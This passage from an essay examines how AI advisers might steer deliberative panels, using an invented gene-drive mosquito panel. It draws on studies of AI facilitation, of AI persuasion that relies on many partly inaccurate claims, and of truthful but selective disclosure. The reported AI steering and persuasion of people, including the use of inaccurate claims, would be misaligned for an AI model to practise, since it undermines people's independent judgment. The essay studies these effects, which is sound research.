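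Several philosophers have built this wider kind of information into accounts of what is right or good. In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Roderick Firth analysed moral claims in terms of how an ideal observer would react. This observer knows all the non-moral facts and can vividly imagine them, including what everyone affected would experience. The observer is also impartial, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. For example, a fear of all insects that began with one childhood sting might not survive it.

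Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), argued that what is good for a person is roughly what a fully informed version of that person, with complete powers of imagination, would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though the informed Lonnie isn't thirsty himself.

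Lonnie's case is easy because he wants to feel better and is wrong about how to do it, so one more fact would settle the matter. David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), considers choices between whole ways of life, where the idealised person must know what each life is like from the inside. He argues that one mind may be unable to hold all of this knowledge. For instance, an Amish person may experience their life as they do partly because they know little about how others live. Someone who arrives with full knowledge of city life can't have the same experience. Even if a person lived each life in turn, with amnesia in between, and recovered all the memories at the end, Sobel doubts that they would have a single stable point of view from which to compare the lives.

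The mosquito panels don't need to compare whole lives, and a defender of Railton could fairly reply that a decent approximation is enough. But the panels still face a smaller version of the problem, because the order of the sessions may affect panelists' judgment. A panelist who first spends an afternoon with the testimony of bereaved parents may then find it hard to take concern for a mosquito species seriously. If the sessions had come in the other order, the same testimony might have seemed tragic but not decisive. It isn't clear which order gives the more informed view.

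### Where reflection can end

In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith develops this into a general argument against the idea that what a person should value depends on what some idealised version of them would value. Idealising someone could mean giving them more facts, more intelligence, more time or more vivid experience, and someone has to decide the order of these changes and which changes of character to allow. Different choices may produce idealised people who care about different things. Asking the idealised person which procedure to trust doesn't help, because someone has to pick a procedure before there is an idealised person to ask. Carlsmith still thinks imagining such people can be useful, but he suspects that at some point a person has to choose what to value, and can't simply discover it by working out where reflection would lead.

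This is a problem for the full-consideration attitude, which Luskin and colleagues treat as a single number for each person on each issue. A panelist might settle at 0.3, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the path that unlimited reflection took. If she now stands at 0.5, her appropriateness is 0.8, 0.9 or 0.7, and the definition gives no reason to prefer any one of these.

We don't know how often reflection behaves like this. People may converge on many questions once they have the facts, and some apparent divergences might disappear if everyone heard the arguments again in a different order. A moral realist, who holds that moral questions have correct answers whatever anyone thinks, would add that if two careful reflections reach contradictory conclusions, at least one conclusion is false. That may be right, but a body can reach a false conclusion without getting a fact wrong, ignoring an argument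 or reasoning badly.

Two bodies can therefore reach different conclusions without either making a mistake, at least in this sense. In the mosquito case, an early conversation might be enough to turn one panel's attention toward the children's deaths and the other's toward the permanence of the change. If such turns happen at random, they will look like noise in the vote counts. But if an adviser tends to raise the same consideration first, ten assisted panels may all lean the same way, and the government would see a consistent gap between assisted and unassisted panels even though nobody in either group had made a mistake.

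## What it means for an adviser to steer a body

If an adviser can tilt ten panels the same way without anyone making a mistake, we need to distinguish its influence from that of the evidence. The natural way is to compare it with an adviser that has the same evidence but leans the other way.

A leaning, in this sense, is a tendency to favour one answer whatever the evidence shows. Suppose the invented mosquito panel's adviser reports that a release would probably spare other species. The adviser is passing on evidence if it would have reported the opposite had the studies found the opposite, but it has a leaning if it would have given a reassuring report whatever they found.

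Let *C*(*E*, *L*) be the number of approvals a panel would give on average if its adviser could draw on evidence *E* and had leaning *L*. Steering is the difference that the leaning makes while the evidence stays fixed:

steering = *C*(*E*, *L*₁) − *C*(*E*, *L*₂)

The formula uses an average because any single vote also contains noise. *E* has to cover everything the adviser could have drawn on, not just what it passed on. Otherwise an adviser could withhold half the studies, and the result would count as a difference in evidence.

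This definition doesn't require a perfectly neutral adviser, which is useful because people who disagree about gene drives would probably also disagree about what counts as neutral. But it can't be used to determine which conclusion is right. If an adviser that favours release produces 12 approvals in the invented panel, and one that opposes it would have produced 8, the adviser's leaning makes a difference of four votes. Either number might be right on the merits, or neither. If the adviser would have favoured release no matter what, the panel could still reach the right answer only by luck.

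### Persuasion, manipulation, error and sycophancy

Persuasion is broader than steering. If a panelist reads a sound study that the adviser found and changes her vote because of it, the adviser has persuaded her without steering her, because she responded to the merits.

Manipulation is narrower in one respect, because on some accounts it requires a particular intention. Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines it as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, such as that beliefs should be true and that people should attend to what is relevant. The manipulator need not lie. Shakespeare's Iago convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful largely through insinuation and red herrings, and a red herring can be true but irrelevant.

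Noggle judges manipulation by the ideals the influencer believes in, just as whether someone is lying depends on what they believe. He therefore accepts that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, although the racist may be doing something worse. By the same reasoning, an adviser that "sincerely" overrated the benefits of gene drives would not be manipulating the panel but could still steer it.

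It is unclear whether an AI system has intentions of the kind Noggle means. He admits that such intentions are hard to identify even in people, because we would have to know what the influencer thinks is appropriate for the other person to feel or believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes a less demanding account from Michael Klenk, who holds that manipulators are negligent because they use a method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person. This would fit a system that a company had trained only to win people over. But the government can look for steering without settling any of this, because the relevant evidence is how the votes change when the adviser's leaning changes.

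An honest error can mislead a panel without steering it. Suppose the adviser misreads a study and says a gene drive could never spread beyond one island. An adviser that leaned against release might make the same mistake. One such error is weak evidence of a leaning, but a long series of errors that all favoured release would suggest that the adviser leans that way, perhaps by checking reassuring claims less carefully.

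Sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with its user, reinforces whatever view the user already holds. A sycophantic adviser would tell panel members who opposed release that their worries were well founded, and tell those who supported it that the case for release was strong. Everyone might become more confident and harder to persuade without the vote count changing.

### Steering without falsehood

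*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far someone can move a decision while telling only the truth. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both start by believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if the chance is at least 50%.

The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. He must then report the full result honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation. She would always acquit if there were no investigation, and would convict 30% of the time if the investigation always revealed the truth.

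The prosecutor does better with a less informative investigation. He designs it so that every guilty defendant gets a result pointing to guilt, and so do three-sevenths of the innocent ones. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

Of the 60 defendants in the column where the result points to guilt, 30 are guilty, so the judge's belief that such a defendant is guilty rises to 50% and she convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

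The judge also gains nothing from the investigation, because she decides 70 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without looking at any evidence. If a defence lawyer ran the investigation, he would prefer to investigate nothing, and the judge would convict nobody. The conviction rate for the same defendants can therefore be anywhere from 0% to 60%, depending on the leaning of whoever decides what to investigate.

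The prosecutor can't change the judge's average belief. She puts the probability of guilt at 50% in 60 cases and at 0% in the other 40, which averages out to the original 30%. He succeeds because she convicts once the probability reaches 50%, so he brings as many cases as possible just up to that threshold and leaves her certain of innocence in the rest. If she had to report a probability instead of a verdict, he couldn't raise the average of her reports. A yes-or-no vote on mosquitoes also has a threshold, so an adviser that chose what to investigate could exploit it in the same way.

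Panelists are usually in a weaker position than the judge. They don't know how the adviser selects what to tell them, and the adviser may know what each study found before deciding which to mention. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the adviser can't conceal findings. This makes their result more striking, but it also means the result doesn't cover selective disclosure, where the adviser leaves out findings it already has.

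Suppose, as a second invented example, that six equally good studies test whether a release would harm other species. Three find that it would, and three find that it would not. A panelist starts with even odds that release is safe, then doubles those odds for each reassuring study she hears about and halves them for each worrying one. If she hears about all six, she ends at 50%. If the adviser describes the three reassuring studies and only one of the worrying ones, the odds become 4 to 1, and she ends at 80%. An adviser with the opposite leaning could bring her down to 20%. Both advisers would have accurately described every study they mentioned.

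She could protect herself by asking how many studies there are and why she heard about these four. That works less well on questions of value, which have no complete list of considerations to ask for. Even accurate nutrition labels may nudge people toward choosing food for health instead of taste, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

### The charity experiments

Parisi, Thain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens when AI facilitates a discussion about real money (*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, 2026). They had groups of three divide $7,200 among nine charities. The study had 846 participants, or 879 counting those who took part twice a second time.

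Each group went through three rounds, with three different charities in each. Members first divided a budget privately, then discussed it by text for five minutes, then divided it privately again. Groups that agreed more closely had more weight in the final donation, so members had a reason to look for consensus.

The first experiment, with 68 groups, compared three models given only a short, generic instruction to help the group agree. The second had 225 groups and used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in two roles. In one round it summarised the discussion, and in another it followed a set of principles for catching common problems, such as agreeing too early or giving no reasons. The remaining round had no facilitator, and the rounds came in random order.

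Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement in either role, but there was little room for an increase because the typical group without a facilitator already reached the top of the 100-point scale. Groups with a facilitator did divide the budget differently. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the principles-based facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one.

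Parisi and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the facilitators often restated the splits members had proposed, including unusual ones. They suggest this may have made an outlying proposal look like a formal option or given the group a number to start from. The shifts tended to be larger for charities on which people's allocations varied more, which is consistent with this explanation. A useful next experiment would have the facilitator do everything except restate proposals.

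They call the effect "algorithmic steering". It is plausibly steering in the sense used here, but the experiment does not establish this, because it compares having a facilitator with having none, not two facilitators with different leanings. If the outlying proposals happened to give the women's charity little, a facilitator that repeated all of them would lower the charity's share without favoring or opposing women's causes. The direction would have come from the participants, and the facilitator would have amplified it.

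The reported *p*-value is below 0.001, which is strong evidence even after allowing for comparisons on nine charities with two facilitators. But if the test counted each person's allocation separately, it ignored the correlation within groups. In the worst case, the design effect for a group of three is 3, which would reduce a result that only just reached that *p*-value from 3.3 standard errors to about 1.9.

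The researchers acknowledge several limits. They chose their sample sizes to measure consensus, so the analysis of steering was exploratory. The chats lasted only five minutes, so we don't know whether the effect would grow or fade in a longer discussion. No group had a human facilitator, so we can't tell whether a person would have moved the money just as much.

Most participants in the second experiment nevertheless preferred a facilitated round to the one without AI, and many explained that the facilitator had organised the discussion or made sure that everyone was heard. The other measures give these explanations little support. Immediately after each round, participants rated how far they had felt heard, averaging 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either facilitator. They also sent slightly fewer messages when a facilitator was present, and the messages were no more evenly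 spread among them. The mosquito panel's satisfaction with its adviser would likewise be a poor reason to rule out steering.

### The Habermas Machine

An earlier Google DeepMind system had a larger role, since it wrote the group's conclusion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published their test of this system, the Habermas Machine, in *Science*, in 2024. The essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains how it works:

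1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how they would rank the candidates.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. Members criticise the winning statement, and the system drafts and selects a revised one in the same way.

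Participants endorsed these statements more than those written by human mediators, and groups ended less divided than they began. In a representative sample of the UK public, separate groups also moved in the same direction on some topics. We would expect this shared movement if deliberation had brought out good arguments, but also if the system had a leaning.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues concluded that bias in the AI did not account for the shifts. Their most relevant evidence is that the initial statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, which leaves less room for bias. The revised statements, however, gave the minority more than its proportional weight. This could be a useful correction to majority dominance or a distortion, depending on one's view of fairness. Even if the weights are proportional across many questions, the wording on a particular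 question could still be slanted.

Tessler also told journalists that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator" (in a report quoted by Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the "Habermas machine"*, 2024). This is reassuring about intent, but a system can influence people without being designed to persuade them. The charity facilitators did so with no instruction to favour any charity.

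The voting rule also matters. An earlier version of the system could give everyone's predicted preferences equal weight or consider only the most dissatisfied person. Suppose 12 members of the mosquito panel want a full release and 8 want none. Equal weighting might produce a statement supporting release with monitoring, while counting only the unhappiest member might produce one supporting a small trial on a remote island. The opinions are identical, so the difference comes entirely from the designers' choice of rule. Neither rule is biased for or against release, but a government that reads only the final statement wouldn't know that the designers had chosen a rule.

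Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raise a related problem in a reply to the study, summarised in MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*. They argue that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand design choices such as the ranking method and the tuning of the model. People who take a statement to be objective may move toward it for that reason, even if it represents the group perfectly well. This is still a hypothesis, and Cohen and Kugelberg call for research on it. The critique in Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human relationships involved in deliberation.

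### What makes an adviser persuasive

The systems described so far had no instruction to persuade people of a position. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models that did. In conversations with 76,977 people in the UK, the models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. Averaged across conditions, they moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with no persuasive conversation. The researchers assigned the positions from a politically balanced list, so the positions' merits are unlikely to explain why people moved toward them so reliably. This is good evidence that an adviser can steer people if someone gives it a leaning.

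The models used one of eight strategies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

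Many of these claims were wrong. An AI fact-checker, validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of them as accurate. The methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it used other strategies.

The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Errors seem to be mostly a by-product of saying a great deal. If so, checking the adviser's facts would make the mosquito panel better informed but might not reduce steering much, because accurate claims that all support one side would persuade about as well.

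Panelists probably couldn't check the claims themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments with newer models and with human persuaders. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated with the share of claims that were inaccurate (0.05). Their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

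These results show what models can do when instructed, in private conversations with paid participants. An adviser that a government asks to inform a panel may have a much weaker leaning, or none, and other panelists can answer its arguments. I treat the 9.4 points as a sign of what is possible with early 2025 models, not as an estimate of what happened to the invented panel.

### Moral advice and moral leanings

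In moral disagreements where facts matter less, people may rely on the recommendation itself. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) studied everyday dilemmas between acting selfishly and acting for others. In the first study, all participants received advice written by a language model, but some believed it came from a human philosopher. Those participants rated their adviser as more trustworthy, but the advice moved both groups equally.

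In the second study, people first used a model that gave either sensible or inappropriate advice. The quality of that advice made no difference to how much the model's next piece of advice persuaded them. In the third study, a recommendation with good reasons was no more persuasive than one with no reasons, although patently absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to any individual piece of advice that seems good enough.

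On this interpretation, an adviser can easily steer a panel through moral advice, because its leaning can influence members without any argument they could examine. Another possible explanation is that the dilemmas were familiar, so a bare recommendation to help someone may have been enough to make people think of the reasons themselves. Panelists would find this harder with gene drives, which most have never considered. The experiments don't show whether reasons would matter more there or people would defer even more.

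Deference matters most if models have systematic moral leanings, and there is some evidence that they do. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025, PNAS) found that models favoured inaction over action in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

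If the government asks whether it should release the mosquitoes, both tendencies count against release. An adviser with these tendencies would have lowered approval in the invented assisted panel, and the 20-point gap would have appeared despite them. If the government asked whether it should refrain from release, one tendency would favour release and the other would count against it. Caution may well be sensible when a decision is hard to reverse, but a model that generally favours inaction would recommend caution even when it wasn't sensible. AI has changed a lot since this study, so the government should test the adviser it actually uses, starting by asking it the question in both wordings.

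### Human briefers and facilitators

A defender of AI advisers could fairly object that people steer panels too. The people who write the unassisted panel's briefing papers, those who choose its witnesses, and the facilitator who decides when to move on may all have views on gene drives.

Humans can also move opinion, as the objection says. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that randomly chosen members of the public shifted people's views by 4.7 points in the direction the researchers assigned. Elite competitive debaters with cash incentives and about eight hours of paid preparation shifted them by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by about 13. The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from quantity, since it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human speed and length, it tied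 with debaters who had received further coaching.

So the unassisted panel's 40% also reflects human influence. Some of the 20-point gap could come from a facilitator in the unassisted panel who leaned against release. It would be unfair to require the AI adviser to have no influence while accepting the human influences without question.

However, the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't make all influence acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into one another, but he still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door on purpose. Similarly, somebody has to decide which mosquito study the panel hears about first, but this doesn't justify choosing the order to win approvals. This objection is weaker against a leaning that nobody intended, which may be the more common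 case.

AI advisers also differ from human ones in how their leanings add up across panels. Suppose a facilitator's leaning typically moves a panel's approval by 10 points in one direction or the other. If ten panels have ten independently chosen facilitators, the leanings partly cancel, and the typical error in the average is 10/√10, or about 3 points. If all ten panels use the same AI adviser, the typical error stays at 10 points. The Texas energy polls were more like the first case, since most of their experts differed from poll to poll.

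Human advisers don't always differ in their leanings. Ten facilitators may share a professional culture, and ten panels often share one briefing paper. A government could also use several AI systems, though they may have similar leanings if developers trained them in similar ways. Opposing witnesses can point out what each other has left out, which is another safeguard that a private conversation with an adviser lacks.

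We don't know how much human steering happens in an ordinary mini-public. We can't infer much about a facilitator trying to be fair from debaters trying to win an argument, and the charity experiments had no human facilitator to compare with the AI. Without that comparison, we can't say whether an AI adviser adds to the steering a panel already experiences or replaces some of it.

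## Separating factual disagreement from disagreement in values

Whatever influenced the two invented mosquito panels, they may disagree about what a release would do or about how much its effects matter. The government would want to know which, because experts can help settle whether a gene drive would harm other species, but they have no special authority on how much a species is worth.

### A model of beliefs and weights

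A simple model treats a person's support for an option as a sum over its outcomes:

support = sum of (believed likelihood or size of each outcome × value weight)

A value weight is how much a person counts an outcome for or against the option, not how likely they think it is. Suppose that after the vote, the government surveys both panels about one benefit, fewer malaria deaths, and one risk, harm to other species. The table gives invented averages for each panel. The risk counts against release, so we subtract it.

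| | Benefit × weight | Risk × weight | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted members | 5 × 1 | 6 × 1 | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Assisted members | 7 × 1 | 4 × 0.5 | 7 − 2 = 5 |

The panels are 6 points apart. To see how much of this comes from beliefs, we can give the unassisted panel the assisted panel's beliefs and keep its weights the same. Its support becomes 7 − 4 = 3, a rise of 4 points. Changing its weights as well adds the remaining 2 points.

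But we could just as well change the weights first. With its own beliefs and the assisted panel's weights, the unassisted panel's support is 5 − (6 × 0.5) = 2, a rise of 3 points, which leaves 3 for beliefs. So beliefs account for either 4 or 3 of the 6 points, depending on which we change first.

The order matters because each belief is multiplied by its weight. The assisted panel thinks the risk is 2 points smaller, which raises support by 2 points if the risk has a weight of 1, but by only 1 point if the weight is 0.5. Similarly, halving the weight changes support more for people who think the risk is large. The order doesn't matter for the benefit, because both panels give it the same weight.

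One solution is to average the results from the two orders, which attributes 3.5 points to beliefs and 2.5 to weights. This is a simple case of the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. Labour economists face the same problem when they compare the average pay of two groups. The Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition splits the pay gap into a part due to differences in characteristics such as education and experience, and a part due to differences in how much each group is paid for them. The split depends on which group's pay rates the economist uses to value the differences in characteristics.

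Averaging treats beliefs and weights evenly, but the result can mislead. The unassisted panel's support turns positive if it adopts the other panel's beliefs alone (3) or weights alone (2). Yet the average attributes 58% of the gap to beliefs, which might suggest that a change in beliefs would get the panel only part of the way to approval. If the government wants to know what the unassisted panel would think once it accepted the other panel's estimates, it should change the beliefs first and ignore the average.

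### What the survey would have to measure

Votes alone can't separate beliefs from weights, because support depends only on their product. A risk of 4 with a weight of 0.5 has the same effect as a risk of 2 with a weight of 1. So the survey has to ask about beliefs in units that mean the same to everyone, such as the chance that another species disappears from the region. A rating out of 10 is less useful because people may rate a danger higher if it is irreversible or imposed on them by someone else.

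The split also depends on how finely the survey describes the outcomes. Suppose a better survey divides harm to other species into permanent losses and temporary declines. The unassisted panel expects 6 points of permanent loss, while the assisted panel expects 2 points of permanent loss and 2 of temporary decline. Both panels give permanent loss a weight of 1 and temporary decline a weight of 0. Support is still −1 in one panel and 5 in the other, but the panels now have identical values, so beliefs explain all 6 points. In the first survey, the assisted panel's belief that half of the harm would be temporary looked like a lack of concern about harm.

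Doing the calculation for each person and then averaging is also safer, because the average of a product can differ from the product of the averages. If one member rates the risk at 2 with a weight of 0.5 and another rates it at 10 with a weight of 1.5, the average rating is 6 and the average weight is 1. Multiplying these gives a subtraction of 6 points. But the risk actually subtracts 1 point for the first member and 15 for the second, an average of 8, because the person who thinks the risk is larger also cares about it more.

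The survey answers, like the votes, are noisy. If individual risk ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, and answers within a panel are as correlated as the votes in the earlier calculation (0.1), the 2-point gap in believed risk is only about 1.5 standard errors.

### Climate policy: the same answer for different reasons

Two groups can agree on a conclusion while disagreeing about values. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, asked both professions about the social discount rate, which determines how much less a government counts a cost or benefit because it comes later. A standard formula is:

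social discount rate = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *δ* is the discount applied to people's wellbeing merely because they live later, *g* is the rate at which people get richer, and *η* is how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. An estimate of *g* is a factual belief about the future, while *δ* and *η* are largely value judgments.

The researchers identified 46 philosophers with expertise on discounting, of whom 29 responded. They compared the answers with an earlier survey of 197 economists. *Discounting Disentangled*, by Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, reports that more than three-quarters of those economists found a discount rate of 2% acceptable, despite disagreeing about procedures. Both professions recommended an average rate of 2.27%, and their forecasts of growth and interest rates did not differ significantly. But the median philosopher chose a *δ* of 0.075% a year,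 compared with 0.5% for the median economist. The philosophers' median *η* was also higher, at 1.25 compared with 1, although that difference could easily be due to chance.

These two differences push the discount rate in opposite directions. With 2% growth, for example, the philosophers' medians give a rate of 2.575% and the economists' give 2.5%. When Nesje and colleagues put the medians into a climate model, the estimated harm from emitting a ton of carbon dioxide in 2020 was $219 with the philosophers' values and $227 with the economists'.

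This agreement depends on the growth forecast. According to the formula, the two sets of medians give exactly the same rate when growth is 1.7%. If everyone expected no growth, a dollar of damage in 100 years would count as about 93 cents under the philosophers' values and 61 cents under the economists'. A change in a shared belief could therefore expose a disagreement in values that previously had no practical effect. The same could be true of two mosquito panels that voted identically.

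Only 10 to 14 philosophers answered each numerical question, and ten growth forecasts are weak evidence that the professions agree about growth. Many philosophers were unwilling to put numbers on the subject. When Nesje and colleagues asked what share of the discount rate should rest on ethical considerations and what share on descriptive ones, one philosopher replied that nobody can assign such proportions, because what justice requires depends on the facts. This is similar to the problem of order in the mosquito case, because how much a value matters depends on the beliefs it is combined with.

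### Taxes: values that contain beliefs

The economist Stefanie Stantcheva, in *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), surveyed 2,784 Americans about income tax and 2,360 about estate tax. She began with a formula for the top tax rate that a person would choose. Without its terms for government waste and for top earners' effects on everyone else, it is:

preferred top rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *ae*)

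*G* is how much the person values an extra dollar for top earners relative to an extra dollar for the average person. The other two terms are factual beliefs about how incomes are distributed at the top (*a*) and how strongly top earners' taxable income responds to tax (*e*).

Suppose, for illustration, that everyone agrees *a* is 1.5. A person who puts no value on extra money for top earners (*G* = 0) would choose a rate of 73% if she thought *e* was 0.25, and 57% if she thought it was 0.5. Someone else who thinks *e* is 0.25 but sets *G* at 0.5 would also choose 57%. The two people who choose 57% would give the same answer to a poll, even though the first worries that high rates would shrink the tax base and the second cares more about what top earners lose.

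Stantcheva asked about each part of this reasoning and then used a Gelbach decomposition, which divides a gap among several explanations and gives the same result whatever order they are added in. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' policy views came mostly from differences over fairness, the benefits of redistribution and how much to trust the government, although they also disagreed about the economic effects of taxes.

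The parties' disagreement may be at least partly about facts. Whether the government wastes money is at least partly a factual question, and so is *G* for some people. Someone who thinks that effort deserves reward will give top earners' dollars more weight if she believes the earners worked hard than if she believes they were lucky, so she could change that weight without changing her principle.

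The study's experiment supports this caution. Stantcheva randomly assigned some people to watch short educational videos. A video explaining who gains and loses from taxes increased support for progressive taxation, and so did one that also covered the economic costs. A video about the economic costs alone had no effect. The videos explained how taxes work without recommending a policy. So explanation changed opinions on a subject where views about fairness accounted for much of the disagreement, perhaps because it gave people information relevant to the values they already had.

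### AI risk: factual disagreement that persists

Evidence and discussion may not resolve a disagreement, even when it is factual. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in 2023 on the question of whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers recruited 11 people who were worried about this and 11 sceptics, mostly "superforecasters" with a strong record on other questions. The participants read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks.

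The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several people who became less worried attributed the change to outside events rather than the discussion. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts as much as possible. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the forecasts of a typical pair of opponents.

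Values don't seem to explain the rest of the disagreement, since some sceptics said that even a 1% risk would be far too high. The groups differed in how soon they expected AI to far surpass people, and in their broader outlook. Sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the worried group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. These forecasts are from 2023 and may not reflect what the participants think now, but they show that careful people can discuss a factual question for weeks and barely converge.

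Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a similar view using a different method. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared optimists with pessimists to find the premises at the root of each disagreement. On existential risk, 40% of these premises concerned causes, 26% forecasts and only 11% values. On jobs, nearly half concerned forecasts and 7% values.

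By contrast, about a third of the disagreements about AI companionship concerned values. For example, Eugenia Kuyda argued on the podcast that conversational AI can reduce loneliness, and Andrew Huberman argued that human interaction is preferable. He disputed whether relief from an artificial partner is the good that her measurements are supposed to capture, but not the measurements themselves.

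The companionship debate was small, and although it had more value disagreements than its mix of premises would predict, the difference was not statistically significant. The method may also underestimate value disagreement in general. Speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated, and the language models had to reconstruct these from the rest of the argument. A podcast guest who thinks her values are obvious may not say enough about them for anyone to notice that others don't share them.

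### Meta-consensus and the Deliberative Reason Index

Perhaps the government should not expect the mosquito panels to agree about either facts or values. The political scientists John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer proposed a less demanding goal called meta-consensus. People reach it when they agree on which considerations are relevant and how those considerations bear on the options, even if they still want different things. Two panelists could agree that the choice depends on children's deaths and the permanence of the change, and understand that one of them supports release to prevent the deaths while the other opposes it because it is permanent.

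The Deliberative Reason Index measures something close to this. Participants privately rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, then rank a short list of policies. For each pair of people, the researcher calculates how closely their ratings correlate and how closely their rankings correlate. If the pair reason consistently, the two correlations should be similar. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives the formula as:

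index = 1 − 2 × (average over all pairs of |correlation of considerations − correlation of preferences|)

A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and random answers give a score near 0. Suppose three panelists, Ana, Ben and Cal, have these invented correlations:

| Pair | Considerations | Preferences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Ana and Cal | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
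| Ben and Cal | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.9 |

The average difference is 0.4, so the index is 0.2. Ana and Cal disagree about nearly everything but hardly lower the index, because their disagreement about policy matches their disagreement about the issue. The index is low because Ben and Cal see the issue similarly but want opposite policies. If discussion raised Ben and Cal's preference correlation to 0.4, the index would rise to 0.73, even though Ana and Cal would still disagree.

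*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) calculated the index before and after 19 deliberative forums in Western countries. The index rose in 16 of them, and deliberation raised it by 0.113 on average in the paper's statistical model. The gains were larger where organisers had spent time at the start building the group, for instance by having members write their own rules for discussion.

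The largest change they describe in detail came from a 12-person citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, on the future of a rough road through the Daintree rainforest. The index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Before deliberating, the jurors agreed about the considerations much more than their policy rankings suggested. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this mismatch to misleading claims from both environmentalists and developers, which had divided people in ways that didn't reflect their views about the forest.

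This is encouraging, because jurors who merely conformed to the majority's policy would have lowered the index. Two of the forums, both in Uppsala, Sweden, shared a control group that only answered the surveys, and the control group's index did not improve substantially, while the forums' did. But the index can't separate facts from values, because statements of both kinds go into the same correlation. The Queensland statements, for example, included a factual claim that erosion from the road was damaging coral reefs and a principle that nobody should develop World Heritage areas. Niemeyer and colleagues accept that facts and values are "often intertwined".

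Steering can also produce a high score, because the index would rise if an adviser persuaded everyone to adopt the same account of which considerations matter and what follows from them. Niemeyer and colleagues think an expert's framing would rarely be comprehensive and persuasive enough to do this in a diverse group, and they found no sign of it in their forums. Steering might be harder to rule out with an AI adviser that answers each member's questions individually.

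The government could still calculate the index for pairs made up of one member from each mosquito panel. If those pairs are consistent, the panels' different votes correspond to different views of the issue, which the government can examine. If they are inconsistent, members who see the issue alike are reaching different conclusions, and something else is affecting the votes.

### When language models deliberate with one another

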